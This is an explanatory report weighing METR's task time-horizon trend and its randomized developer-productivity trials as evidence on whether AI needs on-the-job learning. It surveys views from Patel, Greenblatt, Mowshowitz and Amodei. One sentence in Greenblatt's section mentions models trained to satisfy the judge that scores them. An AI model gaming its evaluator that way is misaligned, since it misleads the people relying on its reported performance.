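# METR's task-length trend and developer trial as evidence on whether AI needs to learn on the job

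## The dispute over on-the-job learning and what evidence could bear on it

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in March 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months. In July 2025 it reported that experienced developers, working on projects they knew well, took 19% longer when METR allowed them to use AI tools. The two results are hard to reconcile, because tools improving that quickly might be expected to speed up skilled people doing ordinary work.

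One proposed answer is that AI models, unlike nearly all employees, can't get better at a particular job by doing it. Some who give this answer also think the missing ability is the main barrier to transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society on a very large scale, for example by automating most office work). Others think models will become transformative without this ability or will soon acquire it.

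### What a model keeps and what it loses

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and the developer freezes them before release. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from the news site Transformer, points out that telling a model it did a good job doesn't change them. When a chatbot seems to remember someone from last week, the software has stored notes in a separate database and added them to the new input.

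Within a session, though, the model can adapt to what its input contains, such as instructions, examples or corrections. This in-context learning doesn't change the weights, and what the model learned is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it and supplies it again. Continual learning, or on-the-job learning, is lasting improvement from experience after a model's release, as an employee improves over months.

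Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, contrasted how people and language models learn on the job in his June essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). He wrote that after six months, a human video editor knows his tastes, the channel and what the audience responds to, without anyone having designed exercises to teach these things. When Patel drafts an essay with a language model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. After he rewrites them, its later suggestions are good, but the improvement doesn't carry over to the next session.

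Developers freeze the weights partly because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, often abruptly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. A model that updated on every user's feedback would also be easy to corrupt. One partial remedy is to train a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones. According to Transformer, this works for small updates but not for large changes of skill.

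The definition of continual learning covers any mechanism that produces lasting improvement. Patel sometimes uses the term more narrowly, to mean changes to the weights, and much of the dispute is about whether lasting improvement requires such changes. An AI that got better at its job over six months by rereading excellent notes every morning would be a continual learner in the broad sense, even though its weights stayed the same.

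### Patel's case

Patel's evidence came mostly from his own difficulties using models. He estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to rewrite transcripts, pick clips to post and co-write essays. These were all short tasks with text as input and output, and he rated the results five out of ten. A new hire might start at the same level, but he could coach the hire, whereas he could only keep rewording the model's instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each beginner away after one mistake and giving the next a page of notes on what went wrong, and he argued that nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes were.

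Patel thought neither of the two existing workarounds for the lack of on-the-job learning was adequate. Developers can train a model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success at tasks, but somebody has to build those tasks, and his human editors had improved without them. Software can also compress a long session into a written summary that the model uses as it continues. Patel found that the coding tool Claude Code would often undo an optimization he had worked out with it earlier, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

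From this, Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had told him to expect white-collar work to be automated within five years even if progress stopped. Patel gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same odds that it could learn as easily as a person in any office job by 2032.

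One podcaster's experience with a handful of editorial tasks doesn't establish much about office work at large. In December Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gave a more general reason. He had been at dinner with a biologist who spent part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table answered that one could easily train a model for that. Patel's point was that one could, and that it wouldn't pay: the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, the next small task is different again, and a working day holds a hundred of them. He also read something into the AI companies' spending. They were paying for simulated workplaces in which models practise using a browser or Excel, which would be wasted effort if models were about to pick up such skills unaided. (He granted that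 it makes sense to teach the common tools once, for everyone.)

In the December essay, Patel also made the remark that comes closest to the METR puzzle, that models were getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. He argued that slow adoption didn't explain this, because firms hire strangers all the time and an AI that could do the work should be easier to take on than a stranger. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

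### Where his critics disagree

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied to Patel that he agreed with much of the June essay, including its doubts about mass automation by then-current models. But he rejected the idea that reinforcement learning differs in kind from how people learn. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning can work like that too. In his view, models do this worse because they judge their own work unreliably, especially once training pushes them to satisfy the judge, and because they learn little from each example (low sample efficiency). He regarded both as differences of degree and thought both were shrinking, though his reply gave no measurements.

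Greenblatt also doubted that learning was usually what held AI back, though Patel's podcast chores might be an exception. In mid-2025 agents couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours for a task, and he thought they failed mostly because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. He expected AI to automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best people do. He also calculated what would happen if AI closed that gap completely. He estimated that a human lifetime of brain activity amounts to about 3×10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, about three thousand times as many. With that much computation, a model that learned as much per operation as a person does would become vastly superhuman almost at once.

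The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the same essay point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argued that models stuck at their current level would still transform the economy, because businesses would rebuild the work around what the models can do instead of waiting for them to fit jobs designed for people. For the lost writing preferences, he suggested collecting examples of past corrections and loading them at the start of each session. For the lost optimization, he suggested writing the reason into the code as a comment, where the model will see it. He contrasted the saxophone teacher in Patel's analogy, who has one page of notes, with a model that can take in hundreds of thousands of words, use tools, and be restarted from the same state any number of times. Mowshowitz also pointed out that in many jobs people cost more than they bring in for years, and that hardly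 anyone had yet invested that much in an AI for a single job. He was inclined to take the other side of both of Patel's bets.

Many of these were proposals he hadn't tried, and he wrote that he didn't yet know whether the code comment worked. Still, they weaken the inference from "Patel couldn't get this to work" to "the models can't do it".

In February 2026 Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, put the question of the video editor to the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable AI would look through the earlier interviews and the history of edits, ask the staff questions, and do the job from that. His broader view is that two things may already be enough. Training on a very wide range of tasks gives a model more knowledge and skill than any one person has, and in-context learning does some of what on-the-job learning does for people, if more weakly and over a shorter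 span. He wasn't certain that this would get all the way to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he was confident that it would generate trillions of dollars in revenue. Continual learning had a good chance of arriving within a year or two anyway. For an AI as good as an editor with six months' experience, his guess was one to three years, at about even odds. Unlike Patel, he does think adoption takes time, since large firms have lawyers, security reviews and thousands of staff to bring round. (Amodei sells the product in question, but he also knows unreleased work that Patel doesn't.)

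Whether a model's context can hold six months on a job depends partly on computer memory. To use what it has read, a model keeps a working record of every token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay, Patel calculated the size of this record for Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta. The record grows by 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens, which Amodei compared to days or weeks of human reading, take up about 320 gigabytes. The model's weights hold only 0.075 bits per token of training data, because 70 billion weights of 16 bits each are spread over 15 trillion tokens. The working record therefore uses about 35 million times as much memory per token as the weights do.

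Amodei calls this an engineering problem, and Patel agrees that newer designs store context more compactly. Patel's deeper objection is that people learn by compressing experience into a few lessons, not by keeping all of it. He thinks a model has to put those lessons in its weights.

### How the argument moved during 2026

Patel's June essay describes one way to do that. In on-policy self-distillation, a developer takes the model after a long session and trains the original model to make the same predictions without the session's context. No one has to build a scored task. The obstacle is again sample efficiency. Products that already update from use, such as the autocomplete in the code editor Cursor, learn one thing from more than 400 million requests a day, and one person's working week provides far less data. Even so, Patel sketched a scenario for the end of 2027 in which an AI works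 beside someone for a week and then, if that person approves, absorbs the week's lessons into its weights.

Researchers are trying other approaches. In late 2025, Google published a design called Nested Learning, in which some layers of the network update quickly and others slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the design probably just made the model forget a little less. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has cofounded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. On the venture firm Sequoia Capital's page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

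By the autumn Patel had changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive, but he still thought models lacked learning abilities that people have. In August his *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still held that an AI can't do a whole job as well as a person if all it can do is write notes to itself between sessions. In November Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, said he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Part of his evidence came from METR, which had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. Eleven days later Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argued that missing learning abilities still hold models back, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical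 problems but "can't be my video editor". He argued that AI can still automate AI research without learning like a person, because a program can score the results. He now expected the automated researchers to find the missing abilities, a route he had called "super implausible" a year earlier.

Mowshowitz had always been the more optimistic about capabilities. That month, he wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that unless people act to slow things down, he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

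### Two claims that often travel together

The argument that transformative AI is a long way off needs two claims. The necessity claim is that AI won't become transformative without continual learning, and the slowness claim is that continual learning will take a long time to arrive. Patel made both in 2025. He now thinks that whole jobs require continual learning but AI research doesn't, and he has dropped the slowness claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, had disagreed with him about the slowness claim in 2025. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, Kokotajlo gave even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028 because he expected automated coding to speed up the search for new methods. Amodei doubts the necessity claim and rejects the slowness claim, and Mowshowitz does both more firmly. Greenblatt is harder to place because he shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for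 dramatic change but thought that most tasks had other bottlenecks.

Even if the necessity claim is true, successive models can keep improving for years at most benchmark tasks without any lasting learning, because those tasks are self-contained and a competent stranger could do them from the instructions. A steep trend therefore doesn't count against the claim. It would begin to do so if the tasks grew so long that a person would have to learn along the way, over weeks or months, and frozen models still kept up. If the claim is true, the trend should slow at around that length, and scores on tasks that depend on one organisation's habits should lag well before then.

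If AI needs to learn on the job, it should help most in real jobs where nobody has much accumulated knowledge, as with new projects and new staff, and least where the worker knows the workplace thoroughly. Better models shouldn't narrow that difference much. This pattern would be more informative than a single productivity figure. A low figure settles little, because unreliable agents, slow adoption and users who haven't learned to use the tools would also produce one. Even a high figure doesn't refute the claim that AI needs to learn on the job if an experienced person works with the AI and supplies what it doesn't know. It would be much stronger evidence against the claim if frozen models worked alone for months, and did well, in a job that takes people months to learn.

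The slowness claim is about when continual learning will arrive, and most benchmarks bear on that only indirectly. A fast trend on software and research tasks makes the claim less likely if AI that can do research finds the missing methods early. A direct test would follow one AI through many sessions in the same job and measure whether it improves. Workplace use could also provide evidence. Until continual learning arrives, an AI's usefulness to a firm should jump when a new model comes out and stay roughly flat in between, apart from what the staff learn about using it and write down for it. If Patel's original dates were right, this pattern should last into the 2030s.

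## The benchmark trend: how long a task AI agents can complete

METR rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, use tools and react to the results. Its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This isn't how long the agent can work by itself, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would.

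### How METR measures it

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six take a person between one and thirty seconds. In one of these, the task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 take from a minute to thirty hours. In one nine-minute task, the agent has to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program scores every task.

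METR then paid skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to do the tasks and timed them. They had about five years' experience on average, knew the field but not the particular project, and generally got the same instructions as the agents. Their 800-odd attempts took 2,529 hours. METR set a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

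Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every run as a success or a failure. It then fitted a curve for each agent:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *h* is the agent's time horizon. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. It equals one half when *x* is zero, which happens when *t* equals *h*. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1 and a horizon of one hour, the curve predicts success in 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks.

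The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. METR (2026) gives the task length for a success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon, *h*, divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which implies a β between about 0.8 and 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes.

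Finally, METR plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, but this is a weak check on the 207-day figure because a curve with only two parameters can't fit the two horizons separately, as Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, explains in a January 2026 note for METR.

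### What later models did to the trend

Progress may have sped up after 2023. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt estimated about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024.

How much the trend sped up depends partly on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The old and new fits used mostly the same models, and METR attributes the change to revised estimates. On the new suite, two early versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. METR thinks the added tasks come from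 a slightly different range of difficulty.

Estimates for single models are much less certain. METR first put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The January suite raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR (2026) corrected a fitting mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file gave about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

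By then the suite was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that prediction much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

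On November 20, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. So METR can now estimate time horizons for models beyond the old suite's range, but it still says the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

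### How far away a month is

METR uses one month of work, 167 hours, as a milestone. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes would take about a 35-fold increase, or 5.1 doublings. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of that model's original interval.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At seven months each | At 143 days each |
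|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min | 6.5 | 46 months | 31 months |
| 4 h 49 min | 5.1 | 36 months | 24 months |
| 20 h 25 min | 3.0 | 21 months | 14 months |

Counting from November 2025, the middle row gives late 2028 at the slower pace and late 2027 at the faster one. The upper end of the interval is eleven times the lower end, but at the slower pace the resulting dates are only about two years apart.

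A year later, the horizon would be about 16 hours at the slower pace and about 28 at the faster one. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a work week, or about 40 hours, which is longer than both. Two more doublings would bring it to a work month, and at 3.6 months each, that would happen around the middle of 2027. However, the task suite changed between the measurements being compared, and a much smaller change in January moved GPT-5's estimated horizon by half.

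### Why the slope is firmer than the numbers

If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

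An error that grows with task length would change the slope, though. That could happen if stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this. Kwa passes on a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because METR mostly estimated the lengths of its longest tasks, a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

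METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They estimated how difficulty rises with length from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. The best models crossed most of that 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, so some of the doublings between them were relatively easy.

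Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each AI's underlying ability and rescaled it, the result was almost identical to METR's trend. But their work does undermine confidence about task lengths that nobody has measured. The suite they analysed stopped at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Someone who thinks long jobs require learning along the way should expect difficulty to start rising faster. The reported work-week horizon suggests that this hasn't happened by 40 hours, at least for tasks a program can score.

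### Would an AI with a one-month horizon learn like a new hire?

METR chose a month partly because new employees finish onboarding and start to be useful at around that point. An AI that could handle a month-long task might therefore pick up context as they do, and then do work that depends on knowing the organisation. If so, in-context learning would be enough, and continuing the trend would overcome the barrier Patel describes without any change to how models store what they learn.

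But a month-long benchmark task needn't involve anything like onboarding. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a score that a program can compute. On its time-horizons page, METR describes a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. The benchmark thus compares an AI new to the project with a person new to it, and it may favor agents without long-term memory because it leaves out the work where such memory helps people most. An AI could pass the one-month mark by writing a large program from a complete specification, without having to find out what a colleague meant.

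Kwa makes a similar point about much longer horizons. Most months-long human projects involve collaboration, but METR's suite has no tasks with repeated exchanges between the agent and a human. He says there is therefore no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or could do the whole job alone.

Still, the longer tasks do require some learning. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating actions that hadn't worked in 12 of its failures. o1 did so in only two, although it was failing at harder tasks. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The drop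 in repeated actions looks like an improvement in learning within a session, and it came from new models, not from experience on the job.

### Whether a finite horizon shows weak learning

Any finite horizon may be a sign that an agent learns poorly during a task. A worker who learned fast enough during a task would recover from mistakes and eventually finish, however long it took. If finite horizons do reflect weak learning, a longer horizon only shows that the weakness takes longer to cause failure. Kwa finds some merit in the argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon.

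In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model that makes this idea easier to test. The model assumes that each minute a task would take a human adds the same small risk that the agent makes a fatal mistake. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the task's length *t*, as *p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*), where the half-life *h* is the time horizon. A constant risk would mean that the agent becomes no less likely to make a fatal mistake as it works, as one might expect if it wasn't learning. Ord noticed that people's success rate in METR's data fell more slowly than the model predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

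His model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% one, while METR's estimates are between a quarter and a sixth. The difference could mean that agents also become less likely to fail as a task goes on, or that some tasks of a given length are easy for an agent and others nearly impossible. There is good evidence for the second explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, where METR's kind of model would predict about 60%. This suggests that agents mostly fail at particular tasks rather than through bad luck along the way. The way success rates fall with task length can't show whether better learning would have helped.

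### Two arguments from the trend

Greenblatt's comparison with engineers who had three hours for a task is persuasive because nobody can do months of learning in three hours, so something else must have been holding the agents back. He seems to have been right about tasks of that length, since later models got past three hours with their weights still frozen. But because they did, his argument no longer explains what limits agents today. Progress has also been faster than his cautious reading of the trend suggested. In August 2025 he noted that horizons hadn't reached the eight hours that very fast progress might have brought, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

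Real work may show more clearly what limits agents now. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, he estimates that the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He inferred the METR-style horizons from an index of other benchmarks, which may make them too long. His method gives the leading model of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, whereas a 50% horizon of one work week would suggest seven to ten hours. Even if he is off by a factor of three, the gap is more than tenfold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

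Patel would expect such a gap between benchmarks and work inside a company, since that work depends on knowing the company. Naam attributes the gap to the work being messier than a benchmark, but his figures can't separate the two explanations. When Kwa and colleagues scored their own tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend, although his comparison covers only June to October.

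Kokotajlo argues that automated research will soon deliver continual learning. His argument doesn't require agents to be good at ordinary jobs, so he can accept that today's models learn poorly and still expect the problem to be short-lived. The step from longer task horizons to automated research is the weak point. Kwa notes that the forecasting model Kokotajlo's group uses is very sensitive to how much easier each further doubling becomes. Changing that assumption can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Research also requires judgment about what to try. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

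Kokotajlo's group has nevertheless shortened its forecast. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that an AI researcher better than the best humans will probably arrive in 2027. The group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, which would leave little more than a year to develop any learning ability such work requires. Its biggest reason was METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, and none of the simple extrapolations it lists uses the time horizon.

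## The randomized trial: experienced developers with and without AI

A long time horizon doesn't show how much time an agent saves the people who work with it, so METR measured that directly in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers do 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

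Earlier studies had mostly found that AI helped, but Becker and colleagues saw problems with what those studies measured. Some had timed people on invented exercises, such as writing a very basic web server, which probably resembles much of the models' training data. Others had counted lines of code or pull requests (changes that a developer submits for review). Those counts can rise without more work getting done, for instance if the code gets wordier or developers split one change into several.

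### How METR ran the trial

The developers worked on open-source projects that averaged ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and most had been software engineers for over a decade. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and split up anything that would take more than two hours. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. If AI was allowed, they could use any tools they liked, including no AI, and otherwise they could still use search engines but no generative tools. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Only 44% had used Cursor before, so METR gave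 the developers basic training.

Another developer usually reviewed the finished work. The participants reported their total time, including time spent on changes the reviewer asked for, and METR used screen recordings to check whether they followed the rules. Because the participants had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't look faster by writing more code or splitting up the work afterwards.

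### A slowdown that nobody noticed

Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. METR corrected for this with a regression that predicts the logarithm of a task's time from its forecast difficulty and whether the developer could use AI.

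The average forecast in every group was for a large saving, and the developers still believed in one after the trial.

| Who | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter |
| The developers, forecast | 24% shorter |
| The developers, looking back | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual completion times, both with AI and without. They could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged how AI affected completion times.

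The lower bound on the slowdown is 2%, so the trial only just rules out that AI made no difference. It is much stronger evidence against the 24% time saving that the developers expected.

### What could have slowed them down

METR listed 21 possible causes of the slowdown and looked for evidence on each in the recordings, surveys, interviews and subsets of the data. It found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't settle the other ten. The five are over-optimism about AI, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, the developers' familiarity with their projects, and project knowledge that nobody had written down. Familiarity and unwritten knowledge have the most to do with on-the-job learning, but the other three could have slowed the developers even without those two.

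Over-optimism, or something like it, must be part of the explanation. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so it would not have slowed them down if they had known when it didn't help and had cared only about speed. In the labelled recordings, they used it in 84% of the cases where they could. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which would be a sensible reason to accept a slower pace. Others said they used it more than usual because of the experiment, but they slowed down about as much as those who used it normally.

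The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. This unreliability would be expected from METR's own benchmark results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and the tasks took two hours on average. With β at 1, METR's curve gives a success rate of one in three at twice the horizon. That rate is too high for these tasks, because the benchmark's times come from people who are new to a project, and they would need longer than these developers did. A slowdown with early-2025 models is therefore compatible with a steep benchmark trend.

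Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complex projects, which often have strict rules about tests, documentation and style. In METR's preliminary tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a change correctly, but they left out documentation or important tests, or broke the style rules. The problem continued with later models. According to METR's *Notes*, a March 2026 analysis found that maintainers (the developers who review and accept changes to a project) would reject about half of recent agents' changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

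Inexperience with the tools looks like a weaker explanation. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

METR had too little data to test the causes of the slowdown separately, and calls its analysis of them speculative. It also warns against generalizing from the main result, which it considers compatible with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. It expected that more reliable, faster or better-prompted AI could speed up even these developers.

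### The follow-up

In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

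METR calls these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the saving. Its main worry is selection effects, which arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of the participants METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers had less reason to work without AI.

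If developers hold back some tasks from the trial, it can miss a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI saves no time on five of them and 60% of the time on the others. AI then saves 30% of the developer's time overall. But if the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI saves no time, the trial will find no effect.

Another problem was that some developers now ran several agents at once. While an agent worked on one task, they turned to an unrelated one, and they found it hard to say afterwards how long each had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

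The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's view that the experiment understates the speed-up, because developers were holding back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. How much time AI would have saved on those tasks is unknown.

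METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, partly because participants said so in conversation, but it describes its data as only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says more confidently that newer models are causing "material acceleration", which the measurements alone don't establish. Still, the 19% slowdown is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects experienced developers' speed.

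### Patel's use of the trial, and Amodei's reply

In his February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel brought up the first trial after Amodei offered coding as a case where AI doesn't need to learn on the job. Amodei said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year, and suggested that it can learn what it needs by reading the code. Patel answered that the developers in "a major study" had felt more productive, but that their output, measured by how much of their work was merged, had fallen by 20%.

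METR's 19% figure is the extra time developers took per task, not a measure of how much they merged. A developer who takes longer over each task but runs several agents at once may still merge more. Patel's main point still holds, because the developers misjudged AI's effect on them by about 40 percentage points. He used the trial to question other people's reports of productivity, not to argue that the models' inability to learn had caused the slowdown.

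Amodei replied that inside Anthropic the gain is "really unambiguous". He said the company is under so much commercial pressure that there is "zero time for feeling like we're productive when we're not", and that it sees the results every few months when it launches a model. Patel then asked why the company with the best coding model never keeps its lead. Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up the work by 15–20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months before, and said that 5% had been too little to matter.

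People could easily mistakenly perceive a gain of that size. The experienced developers in the trial misjudged AI's effect on work they had just finished by at least twice as much. Model launches are better evidence than feelings, but Anthropic can't compare itself with a version of the company that works without AI, and extra computing power could also speed up its progress. Still, the trial doesn't show that Amodei was wrong, because he was talking about a whole company and newer models.

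METR (2026) was also wary of the self-reports in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It judged that a survey of staff about their use of the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and METR's earlier research showing that people answer such questions badly.

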